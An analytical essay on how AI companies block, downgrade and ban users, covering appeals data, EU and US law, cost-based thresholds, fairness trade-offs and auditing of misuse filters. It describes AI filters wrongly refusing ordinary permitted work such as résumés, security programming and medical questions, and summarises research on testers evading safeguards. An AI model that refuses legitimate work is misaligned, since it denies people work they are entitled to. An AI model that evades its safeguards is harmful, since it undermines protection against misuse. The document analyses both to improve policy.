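The closest comparison to an AI company's bans comes from Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews decisions by Facebook, TikTok and other social media platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. When the centre could see the disputed content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of all cases but in only 35% of account suspensions. Platforms seldom supplied the content, so the centre decided fewer than 150 suspension cases this way, out of more than 5,000 it was entitled to review. If platforms supplied the content mostly when they expected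 to win, the 35% figure underestimates how often the centre would have disagreed across all of those suspensions.

When a platform doesn't supply the content, the centre can decide for the user by default. It did so 7,378 times, compared with 1,714 reversals after a review and 1,193 decisions in the platform's favour. Including the defaults would raise its overturn rate from 59% to 88%. Maynard's analysis found that platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes decided by outside bodies in late 2025. Many of those losses may have been defaults, in which nobody had examined the content. That would be a simpler explanation than the two Maynard considers, which are that only the strongest cases get that far or that platforms judge themselves too generously.

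Appeals Centre Europe also hears complaints that a platform has left harmful content up. It sided with the person complaining in 63% of the roughly 2,100 such cases it reviewed, compared with 52% for removed content. People harmed by a missed violation on social media can therefore contest it, at least when they can see the post. People harmed by misuse of ChatGPT or Claude rarely have that option, so appeals at AI companies reveal some false positives but no false negatives. A company judged on its overturn rate alone could improve it by rejecting more valid appeals, or by banning only the most obvious misusers.

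### Who can appeal well

Having an audience may speed up an appeal. Noah, whose complaint, according to Sharma, drew comments from Elon Musk and Epic Games head Tim Sweeney, got his account back within a day. The company Belo also got its account back within a day. Users with no audience have reported waiting weeks.

Ordinary appeals sometimes succeed quickly as well. In *Appeal*, a post on Google's AI forum, a subscriber describes regaining access to Antigravity and Google's command-line tool in three days. The subscriber had assumed that an outside tool called OpenClaw caused the suspension, and acknowledged Google's policy on such tools in the appeal. After a second suspension, the subscriber blamed an extension that automatically sent messages to reset a usage quota. If that diagnosis is right, the first appeal succeeded with the wrong explanation while the extension stayed in place.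 Google could then have prevented the second suspension by naming the extension the first time.

An appeal that asks users to acknowledge a rule works better for people who broke it than for people who didn't. An innocent user must either admit to a violation they didn't commit or dispute the decision through a form that may have no space for an explanation.

The user who waited two weeks for an answer about the Gemini API could not open a technical support ticket because the account included only billing support, and an attempt to buy better support failed. An employer with a support contract would at least have given the user someone else to ask.

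Writing well in English is another advantage. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* asks for communications in English and says the company will translate messages in other languages and reply in English. This request comes directly after the instructions for public authorities, so it may not apply to users' appeals. The contact point for EU users is an AI chat. Appeals Centre Europe provides its forms in seven languages, but it doesn't handle disputes with AI companies. It takes 65 days on average to decide a case.

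People with little time or confidence may also fear making things worse. OpenAI warns that it may act against users who misuse the complaints process, for instance by submitting "manifestly unfounded notices". Such rules are meant to stop junk appeals from delaying honest ones, but they can affect many people. Maynard counts about 1.5 million suspensions at YouTube for manifestly unfounded complaints in half a year. If OpenAI rejects an appeal without giving a reason, the user can't easily judge whether a second attempt would seem persistent or abusive.

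Differences in who appeals also affect the statistics. Suppose a monitor wrongly bans 1,000 fluent English speakers and 1,000 people who speak little English. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second appeal, and reviewers reverse half of the appealed bans, the company will record 250 mistakes in the first group and 50 in the second. An engineer who used those reversals to decide which errors to fix would conclude that the monitor wrongly bans five times as many people in the first group as in the second.

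## What the law requires and who pays under it

Unless a law says otherwise, a wrongly banned user bears the loss, because the contract lets the company end the service and limits what it owes. OpenAI's December 2024 US terms of use allow it to suspend an account if it determines that the user broke its rules or could cause harm. Because the decision rests on OpenAI's own judgement, an honest mistake isn't obviously a breach of contract. Even if the user proves a breach, the terms cap OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months. A subscriber who has paid $200 a month for a year could recover at most $2,400, and someone with years of notes in a free account could recover at most $100.

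EU law overrides parts of such contracts. Under the directive on unfair contract terms, a consumer can challenge a clause that lets a company end the contract at its discretion or keep money for services it hasn't yet supplied. That helps with the unused part of a subscription, but the consumer may have to go to court over a few hundred euros.

### Who is owed reasons and an appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online services restrict their users. The text published by the Council of the EU sets out the Act's duties in tiers, each adding to the one before.

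| Kind of service | What defines it | What it owes users |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediary service | Transmits, caches or stores what users provide; includes search engines | Proportionate enforcement, a contact point that doesn't rely only on automated tools, and yearly reports that include error rates |
| Hosting service | Stores information at the user's request | Also a statement of reasons for restrictions |
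| Online platform | Also spreads that information to the public | Also a free complaints system and access to outside dispute bodies |
| Very large platform or search engine | Has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Also risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers |

A statement of reasons has to give the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke, any use of automated tools and the ways to contest the decision. An email like the one rvarella received, which mentions only activity that OpenAI's policies don't permit, would probably fall short. With a proper statement, someone whose résumés or tool names set off a monitor could explain the mistake.

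Online platforms must also accept complaints for at least six months after a decision. They can't decide these complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the outcome. This would prevent software from rejecting complaints on its own, but it might still allow a reviewer to approve the software's suggestion after a few seconds.

These rights apply only to company decisions on a closed list, as Husovec (2024) explains in *Fair Moderation Process*. The list includes account bans and suspending the service "in whole or in part", and a user could argue that a filter block or a fallback is a partial suspension. But the list seems to have been written with removed posts and closed accounts in mind, and a court might well find that one unanswered question is too small a restriction to count. Husovec has some sympathy for making the procedure stricter as the harm to the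 user grows, which would also give banned users more protection than users who are only blocked.

The company must also have acted because of information the user provided. A ban for asking about malware easily meets this condition. Bans for a suspicious login or a shared payment card are less clear cases, although Husovec reads the law as covering users' behaviour as well as their content.

### Why chatbots fit badly

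Lawmakers wrote the DSA with social media, marketplaces and search engines in mind. A private conversation with Claude isn't spread to the public, so that alone doesn't make Claude an online platform. Its users therefore have a weak claim to the DSA's strongest protections for someone contesting a ban, which are the complaints system and the outside dispute bodies.

The duty to give reasons may still apply, because chatbots store conversations and uploaded files for their users. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues on these grounds that ChatGPT is a hosting service, and also partly a platform, because users can publish custom versions called GPTs. The paper argues that search engines in general are hosting services too, since they keep users' queries to personalise results, but it acknowledges that scholars have not agreed on this. ChatGPT users have a better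 argument than users of an ordinary search engine, because they return to their saved conversations, whereas few people type a search query in order to have it stored.

The companies differ on which features they treat as covered. Anthropic doesn't list the covered features of Claude.ai, but its overview describes blocking web addresses through an outside search provider, so web search is presumably one of them. The overview also says that the EU's reporting templates don't always suit such a service. OpenAI's report covers more, including the chat itself and the catalogue of GPTs. It says users can challenge "certain" decisions through the complaints system that the DSA requires of platforms, but doesn't specify whether these include a ban for something typed in a private chat.

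A user's rights could therefore depend on which feature was involved, even if the complaint was the same. If OpenAI removed a GPT from its public catalogue, the author would have a good case for a right to complain and to get an outside review, but might have neither right if OpenAI blocked the same text in a private chat.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* bases ChatGPT's August designation on its number of EU users. OpenAI counted about 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU over the six months to 30 September, about four times the threshold for designation.

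The designation does little for an individual who has lost an account. The new duties listed in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) do not include a personal right of appeal. The rights to complain and to take a complaint to an outside body belong to users of online platforms, and the Commission designated ChatGPT a search engine instead. But the platform label would have had a drawback, as Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. Platforms get legal protection because their users supply the content, so applying the label to a chatbot would imply that its answers also come from someone else.

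It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. According to Stan, a request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the new duties, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's description of ChatGPT as a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function could be included as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI has to assess along with those of its search engine.

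If they are right, the designation could help groups of users more than individuals. The risks OpenAI must assess include harm to fundamental rights, which could cover a monitor that wrongly flags one dialect far more often than another. Approved researchers could then request the data needed to check. OpenAI must also publish its terms in the official languages of all the EU countries where it offers the service, which would help users who struggle with English.

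Stan puts the maximum fine at 6% of global revenue. A fine may persuade a company to reduce its errors, but a banned user receives none of the money. The DSA also lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of its duties. A company that gives proper reasons and considers the appeal carefully but still reaches the wrong conclusion may not have breached any duty.

### What the outside dispute bodies achieve

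The DSA shifts the cost of a dispute from social media users to the platform. Users can complain to an outside body for little or no money. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and reimburses the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user doesn't have to cover its costs unless the body finds that the user clearly acted in bad faith. But the body can't force the platform to restore anything.

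*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, shows how much that matters. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found most of the platform decisions it examined unjustified. The final outcome matched its recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok and less than 7% of the time at Meta. Two of the writers work for User Rights and the others for Tremau, which sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth, which makes the low figures for Meta more convincing.

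Some of the quickest corrections come before any ruling, when the body sends the user's explanation to the platform and the platform reverses its decision. User Rights settled 35.8% of its completed cases this way. An AI company could do the same without an outside body by having a second reviewer consider appeals that contain new information.

The system works worst for account suspensions. Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the last piece of content that led to the suspension. Some platforms reply that they can't find it, and others send only the short biography from the user's profile. Some argue that the law doesn't cover bans for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules, but the centre says this is incorrect. If the content hasn't arrived after 30 days, the centre may issue a default ruling, which doesn't settle whether the user broke the rules. Default rulings made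 up 72% of all its decisions. The centre says frustrated users write to it every week.

A review can restore an account's standing when the platform cooperates. TikTok had suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, but the centre found that the content did not degrade anyone. It recommended restoring the content and removing the penalty from the account, and TikTok did both.

The centre wants platforms to supply the content in every eligible case, and it is discussing common standards with them, the national regulators and the Commission. Those standards would need to change for AI companies. If a monitor bans an account for a pattern across months of conversations, the company may have no single last violation to send. The user would also have to let an outside reviewer read private conversations.

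Even on social media, the system doesn't cover some of the mistakes that AI users complain about. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't take disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so it would have turned away someone in jungwuk's position. Eder and colleagues report that the Hungarian body rejected cases over suspensions of hacked accounts because it saw no decision that the user could challenge. It might also have rejected a complaint from Noah, whose suspension Google blamed on its anti-hijacking systems.

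### The right to a human decision

European data-protection law applies whether or not a chatbot is a platform. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

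A single filter block almost certainly isn't significant enough, because the user can rephrase the question and the law's own examples, automatic refusal of credit and automated recruitment, are more serious. A ban from an account that someone depends on for work or income is much more likely to qualify. A long series of blocks falls somewhere in between. A freelance security researcher whose legitimate requests are blocked every day might lose as much work as someone who is banned, but would have to persuade a court to treat hundreds of small decisions as one.

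A company may answer that its staff review bans, so the decision isn't solely automated. The EU's Court of Justice made that defence harder in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated scores and banks decided whether to lend, so SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a classifier's score could count as the decision if reviewers nearly always follow it. However, SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, while a platform's classifier and reviewers are part of the same company.

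Age checks are closer to the facts of that case. If Anthropic simply follows Yoti's pass or fail result, an adult who looks young could argue that Yoti's estimate is itself the decision. The user would still have to show that losing access to Claude is a significant effect.

In 2024, the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to an online account. X had restricted the visibility of Danny Mekić's account after he posted about a proposed EU law on child abuse material. The court found that the restriction was an automated decision that significantly affected him, and that X had breached the DSA's duty to give reasons. Mekić had to bring the case himself. His situation also differs from that of a casual user who loses a private assistant, because he used the account professionally and the restriction applied to posts that others could see.

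The GDPR may be more useful for recovering data than for reversing a ban. Anyone can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, and the company normally has one month to respond. A banned student could use this right to get research notes back even if the ban was correct. A company like Belo can't use these rights for itself, because they belong only to individuals.

Businesses have had separate protection under a 2019 EU regulation on online intermediaries. It requires intermediaries to give reasons for a suspension and, in most cases, 30 days' notice before ending the whole service. But it covers services through which businesses reach consumers, such as marketplaces and app stores, so it does not protect a company that only uses Claude for its own work. The DSA left this regulation in place, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing it as part of a package to simplify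 digital law. A business that wants to rely on it would need to check whether the repeal has taken effect.

### The United States

American law leaves more of the loss with the user. The constitutional right to free speech limits the government, not private companies, and no general federal law requires a company to explain a ban or hear an appeal, so users mainly have to rely on contract and consumer law.

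Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act makes contract claims harder to win. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and courts have often used it to dismiss suits over closed accounts. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred a journalist's claims over her permanent ban, including breach of contract.

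A later ruling, *Calise v. Meta* (2024), left more room for users. A federal appeals court allowed contract claims from users who said that Meta had broken its promise to act against fraudulent advertisements. The court reasoned that a company's promise can create a duty separate from its role as a publisher. A banned AI user could try the same argument if the company had promised, for example, that a person would review every appeal. OpenAI says only that it "may" give reasons or reassess a decision, which leaves users little to enforce.

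Neither case concerned an AI account. Section 230 may protect an AI company less, since the company's own model writes the answers and nobody else sees the user's prompts. But a company that bans someone for their prompts could argue that it is acting on information the user provided. OpenAI's 2024 terms require most disputes with American users to go to private arbitration and bar class actions, unless the user opts out within 30 days. Arbitration can be cheaper than a lawsuit, but it produces few public rulings that would help later users.

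Consumer law deals better with deception than with error. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and many state laws let consumers sue. Anthropic's abandoned plan to give AI developers worse answers without telling them would have been easier to challenge than an announced fallback, because those users would have paid for one thing and unknowingly received another. Anthropic could still have pointed to its disclosure in the system card, though.

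The law protects companies most strongly when they report child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires them to report what they find and punishes those that knowingly fail to. It also protects them from most lawsuits over the reports, with exceptions for intentional misconduct, malice and some reckless conduct. An innocent parent reported because a classifier misread a photograph would therefore find it very hard to recover their legal fees. This protection has a good purpose, since a company that feared being sued might hesitate to report that a child is in danger, but it leaves the person reported to bear all the expense and harm of an honest mistake.

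In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. Unlike OpenAI's users, Adams had not agreed to a cap on liability. If courts accept such claims, missing one dangerous user could cost a company millions, while wrongly banning a harmless one costs at most a refund or a small capped payment. Accepting them would compensate some victims but also give companies a financial reason to flag more people.

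### Which costs the law moves

| The user's cost | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the reason for a ban | The company must explain, if the chatbot counts as a hosting service | No general duty to explain |
| Contesting a ban | Human review if the decision was automated and significant; an outside body only for platform features | Whatever the contract offers |
| Unused subscription fees | A consumer can challenge terms that let the company keep them | Depends on the contract and state law |
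| Lost conversations | A right to a copy of personal data | Similar rights in some states, such as California |
| Lost income | Compensation if the user proves a breach and the resulting loss | Usually capped by contract |
| A blocked message or fallback | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| A mistaken report of child abuse | Possibly a data-protection claim | Broad immunity for the company |

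EU law makes the company bear some of the cost of explaining its decisions, reviewing them and returning data. It rarely makes the company pay for the lost work, and American law does so even less often.

Neither system does much about the most common errors. A biologist who gets a weaker answer every day has no ban to appeal and would struggle to put a price on each lost answer. The same is true of a dialect speaker whose prompts fail more often than other people's, although EU regulators might eventually treat the pattern as a systemic risk. Clients and colleagues who depended on a banned account usually have no contract with the AI company, so they can complain only to the account holder, who may then have to compensate them as well.

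## How the distribution of errors should shape deployment

Since the law rarely makes a company pay for a wrongful block, each company largely decides for itself how much suspicion is enough to act on. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out a general rule for such decisions, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Sometimes that means treating something as misuse when it is probably legitimate. For example, a bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely genuine, because a fraud would cost it far more than annoying a customer would.

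### A separate threshold for each response

Let p be the probability that a request is misuse, C_FP the cost of acting against a legitimate user, and C_FN the cost of missing real misuse. If the platform acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

This version assumes that correct decisions cause no loss. It also requires measuring every outcome against the same baseline, which Elkan warns people often fail to do. A company that counts a missed attack as a loss of 10,000 and a prevented one as a gain of 10,000 counts the same harm twice, which halves the threshold.

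If a missed attack is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the platform should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being misuse. If a wrongful ban is 100 times as bad as a wrongful block, it should ban a user only when the chance of misuse is above about 1%. These ratios are hypothetical, as are the other figures in this table.

| Response | Cost of a mistake, in wrongful blocks | Act when the probability of misuse exceeds |
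|---|---|---|
| Fallback to a weaker model | 0.2 | 0.002% |
| Block | 1 | 0.01% |
| Ban | 100 | 1% |
| Report to the police | 10,000 | 50% |

A platform that used one threshold for all four responses would either report thousands of innocent people or let through attacks that a mild fallback could have stopped. The threshold should also depend on the type of misuse. If a missed spam message is just twice as bad as a wrongful block, the platform should block a message only when it is more than 33% likely to be spam.

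Of the users banned at exactly the 1% threshold, 99 in every 100 would be innocent. Some people will find this shocking, and may think that the assumed costs are wrong or that punishing an innocent person is bad in a way that no sum of costs captures. The 1% threshold also assumes that the only alternative to a ban is doing nothing, but the platform could block the request instead. If blocking already prevents nine-tenths of the harm, a ban prevents only the remaining 1,000 units and adds 99 units of cost if the user is innocent. The threshold for going from a block to a ban is then about 9%.

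*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reaches a similar position from legal principles. It applies a three-part test from the law of proportionality to platforms that restrict AI agents. A restriction must serve its aim, no milder measure could achieve the same aim, and its harms must not outweigh its benefits. A ban fails the second part if a block would have worked as well.

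The rule depends on the actual probability of misuse, which often differs from a classifier's score. Developers commonly train classifiers on data with a far higher share of misuse than the platform receives. Elkan shows how to correct for this, provided that the misuse and the legitimate use in the training data each resemble their counterparts on the platform. Suppose half of the training examples were misuse and the classifier gives a request a score of 99%. If one in 100,000 requests on the platform is misuse, the actual probability that this request is misuse is about 0.1%. By the figures above, that is high enough for a block but much too low for a ban.

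### Whose costs count

The costs in the formula could be everyone's or only the company's. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) makes this point about banks, whose most profitable threshold for granting loans may differ from the one best for society.

AI companies bear only part of the losses from either kind of error. Suppose a wrongful block costs the user $20 in lost time and the company 10 cents in lost business, while a missed attack costs strangers $200,000. Counting everyone's losses, the filter should block a request when the probability of an attack exceeds about 0.01%. If a missed attack costs the company only $100 on average, the company does best with a threshold of 0.1%, which lets through too much misuse. If it expects to lose $10,000 through bad press and political trouble, it does best with a threshold of 0.001%, which blocks too many people.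 A company that follows its own interests could therefore make its filters either too strict or too loose.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a classification of AI harms drawn from social media posts, describes "profound helplessness" among users who can't reach a human. Apart from an occasional refund, almost none of a banned user's losses appear in the company's accounts.

The victims of missed misuse are even easier to overlook, since they usually can't trace the harm to an AI company and have no subscription to cancel. Companies feel these losses mainly through scandals, lawsuits and government action, which tend to follow dramatic, traceable harm. Companies are therefore likely to guard more carefully against a spectacular attack than against thousands of small frauds, even if the frauds do more damage in total.

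Governments have put pressure on companies over the first kind of risk. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an essay by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes how US officials improvised a response to Fable's release because they feared people could get around its safeguards. Export controls followed, and Anthropic then added a classifier that interrupted ordinary programming more often. Nobody exerts comparable pressure on behalf of the programmers, or of people who lose money to routine scams.

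### How far rare catastrophes justify broad filters

Broad filters are easiest to defend when the worst outcome is a pandemic. If a missed attack is 100 million times as bad as a wrongful block, the platform should block any request with more than about a 1 in 100 million chance of contributing to an attack, which would include almost all questions about dangerous viruses. A company can also apologise to a blocked scientist and loosen the filter later, but it can't undo an epidemic. And the people who would die never agreed to the risk, whereas users chose to use the product.

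A misuse filter doesn't have to be impenetrable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) models safeguards as something that slows attackers down. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set level. In the paper's example, a developer pays testers to evade the safeguards and measures how long it takes them. Experts estimate how long amateur attackers would persist and how their chance of success grows with time.

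Suppose an attacker needs 400 answers and could get 20 a day from an unguarded model, so the work takes 20 days. If getting around the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success. Anyone who would give up after a month now fails, even though every safeguard can be beaten.

This argument for broad filters depends on two assumptions. The first is that the filter stops the harm, but an attacker might use another model instead. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 398 hazardous biology questions to 52 models. The least guarded, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of them. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were correct or useful, so a stronger model might still give an attacker much more help. They also cite a randomised trial in which models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall help with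 laboratory work. But so many participants in both groups failed to finish that the trial could have missed a real effect, and today's models are much more capable.

If a filter prevents only a share s of the harm from the misuse it catches, the threshold becomes C_FP ÷ (C_FP + s × C_FN). For an attack 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, a filter that prevents 1% of the harm should block only when the probability of misuse is above about 1%, instead of 0.01%. For the pandemic, the threshold rises only to about one in a million. Permissive models, which blocked users can turn to instead, therefore weaken the case for broad filters against moderate harms much more than against extreme ones.

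The second assumption is that blocked work has little value. A typical wrongful block may waste only a few minutes of someone's time, but some might stop work that would have led to a treatment. Suppose one in a billion flagged requests would, if answered, lead to an attack that kills a million people. Answering a flagged request would then cause 0.001 expected deaths. If one in a million wrongful blocks delays a treatment long enough that 1,000 people die, each wrongful block also causes 0.001 expected deaths. Like the victims of an attack, these patients are strangers to the company, and they are no more likely to complain.

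Nobody can measure either of those probabilities well, so it is a mistake to multiply a tiny chance of disaster by an enormous loss while valuing the blocked research at a few minutes of a scientist's time. The case for blocking is strongest where a model adds a lot to what an attacker can find elsewhere and few legitimate users need the answer. It was much weaker for the students and clinicians Fable 5's broad launch filter caught.

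Work by Clymer and colleagues also supports narrower filters, although they don't make that argument themselves. In their example simulation, someone discovers a method that defeats all the safeguards, and three months pass before the risk exceeds the acceptable level. A developer that can repair its safeguards within a month therefore doesn't need as wide a safety margin in advance. This reasoning applies only to attacks that take weeks to prepare, and the simulation's inputs are illustrative.

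The paper's safety case sets a limit on large-scale harm but none on harm to legitimate users. Its warning against excessive caution mentions only the burden on AI companies. Its estimates are deliberately pessimistic at nearly every step, and without a limit on wrongful blocks, nothing in the argument counteracts that pessimism. A developer could add a second claim, for example that the safeguards wrongly block no more than 1% of legitimate requests in any profession or language, and support it with audits.

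### Why groups can't be treated equally on every measure

Even a company that counted everyone's costs would have to decide how to spread the errors. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists had shown that it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its maker replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right, because the measures are linked:

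false-positive rate = (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have different base rates of misuse but a monitor has the same precision and miss rate for both, its false-positive rates for the two groups must differ. This would happen if, for example, 1% of requests about network security and 0.1% of requests about web design were misuse, and the monitor had a precision of 50% and missed 10% of the misuse in both groups.

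| | Network security | Web design |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Misuse | 1,000 | 100 |
| Misuse that the monitor flags | 900 | 90 |
| Legitimate requests that it flags | 900 | 90 |
| **Precision** | **50%** | **50%** |
| **False-positive rate** | **0.91%** | **0.09%** |

Legitimate security workers are ten times as likely as legitimate web designers to be flagged. If the company improved its classifier until the false-positive rate for security requests was 0.09%, the same as for web design, and the miss rate did not change, precision for security requests would rise to 91%. Web designers could then complain that half the flags against them were still wrong.

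Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: a given score should correspond to the same probability of guilt in every group, the average score of innocent people should be the same in every group, and the average score of guilty people should be the same in every group. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect, and they can hold approximately only if one of these is approximately true.

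Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, are more optimistic. They found that many models can come close to equality on several measures at once if the people using them tolerate small gaps, and they suggest that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false-positive rates may be acceptable in some settings. The difference in the example above is only 0.8 points. But if errors are independent, a security worker who makes 100 legitimate requests has a 60% chance of at least one wrongful flag, while a web designer who makes the same number has a 9% chance. When misuse is rare, a gap that looks negligible in percentage points can be very large as a ratio, which is what users will notice.

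These results apply only to groups that misuse the platform at different rates, so companies can use them to justify less than they might like. Misuse rates plausibly differ between subjects, but there is no evidence that speakers of Chicano English ask for forbidden images more often than other people. If the rates are equal, the mathematics does not prevent equal error rates, and a filter that flags these speakers' harmless prompts three times as often works worse for them.

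### Choosing a standard

Corbett-Davies and Goel would apply one threshold to everyone. Two requests with the same probability of misuse would get the same response, whatever groups the users belong to, even if error rates then differed between groups. Equalising false-positive rates instead would mean allowing security requests that are riskier than the web-design requests the platform blocks.

Their standard requires good estimates of individual risk. They describe a bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood. Its risk scores can be accurate on average while it turns away reliable borrowers in poor areas. A filter that assigns every virology question the average risk of virology does much the same. Their other main example supports using information about groups. Women with a score of seven on the court tool reoffended less than half the time, compared with more than 60% of the time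 for men with the same score, so ignoring sex made women look more dangerous than they were. By the same reasoning, if a user's verified profession lowers the estimated risk, a platform should take it into account.

However, the single-threshold standard also permits profiling. If holders of a certain passport misused the platform slightly more often, a company could treat all of them as higher risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that a single threshold may be wrong when errors harm some people more than others, or when a decision about one person affects many others. Both can happen on AI platforms, where the tenth wrongful block in a week probably does more damage than the first.

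Requiring equal false-positive rates would protect innocent members of a suspected group, but philosophers disagree about whether equal rates measure fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that they don't. Hedden uses an imagined case in which people receive coins to argue more broadly that most statistical criteria aren't necessary for fairness. A reply published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts this for some systems but maintains that the criteria are still relevant, and perhaps necessary, for some of the most widely used ones. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (2024), Nielsen and Stewart seek a compromise by weakening the requirement that scores mean the same thing in each group just enough to make it compatible with equal error rates.

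The best standard for distributing a misuse monitor's errors probably depends on the groups being compared. Dialect and native language are not useful evidence of intent, so a platform should aim for equal false-positive rates across those groups and treat a large gap as a defect. Subjects such as virology and hacking differ in risk. For them, it makes sense to use one threshold, limit how often the monitor may wrongly flag any one profession, and offer verified access to people whose profession would otherwise exceed that limit. The limit would let some extra misuse through, so it should be higher where a missed attack could kill people.

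### Finding the errors

A company can't apply any of these standards until it knows which users its errors affect. The easiest way to find out is to run a silent trial before launch, in which the new monitor scores real traffic and records what it would have blocked while the old monitor continues to make the decisions. If virologists send one request in 10,000, a trial on 10 million requests would include about 1,000 of theirs, enough for a rough estimate of how often the monitor would block them. Anthropic's researchers have compared classifier designs on live traffic, so the company could run such a trial. A trial could have shown before Fable 5's launch how many ordinary medical requests its filter would block, though it might not have changed the launch, since Anthropic chose the broad filter deliberately.

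*Clio* (2024) demonstrates a way to find overlooked errors, using an Anthropic system that groups Claude conversations by topic without analysts having to read them all. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how worrying each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5, and compared the average rating for each topic with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the topics on which they disagreed were useful for finding errors the classifiers had made.

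The classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications, perhaps because a résumé contains personal details that a stalker might collect. They also wrongly flagged programming questions related to security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. In the same comparison, the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material, and they caught only 60% of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence.

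This method doesn't rely on complaints, so it can detect errors that affect people who never appeal. But the researchers treated one AI model's ratings as the truth, and a classifier and a rater could share the same bias about a dialect. *Clio* also can't find rare events, such as a single serious attack. The problems it does find may come back after they are fixed. Two years later, some complaints about OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters again involved résumés, although the newer cases concerned security jobs and may have had a different cause.

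People would check the automated ratings through random audits. Reviewers can estimate what share of flags are correct by reading a few hundred randomly chosen flags of each type, and could re-review a sample of bans the same way. Missed misuse is much harder to sample. If one request in 100,000 is misuse and the monitor catches 95% of it, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests has only about a 0.5% chance of containing a single miss. Auditors therefore have to concentrate on requests that scored just below the threshold and plant test attacks.

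Companies should break down their published results enough for users to see the error rates for people like them. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report false-positive rates on benign prompts, with results for each category of biological risk. It also recommends separate figures for each major way of offering a model, because the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms. Companies could add results by language by testing paired prompts. To add results by profession, they could start with the users of their verified-access programmes, whose work they already know, though unverified professionals probably fare worse.

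One round of testing isn't enough, because a model's refusal rate can change within weeks. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July, weeks after their first tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous questions had risen by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15.

### Rules that follow the level of hazard

A rule that covers all of biology has to apply one threshold to questions with very different risks. *BioTIER*, from SecureBio, divides the subject into three levels. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts.

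| Level | Examples | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | Obtaining live high-risk pathogens, evading checks on DNA orders | 249 | Nobody except specially vetted safety testers |
| Dual-use biomedicine | Detailed methods for engineering viruses | 149 | Verified scientists |
| Related biology | Ordinary biology, and general questions about risky topics | 144 | Everyone |

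This fits the cost-based rule well. A missed request at the top level could do far more harm than one at the second, and fewer legitimate users need the answer, so both favour a lower threshold there.

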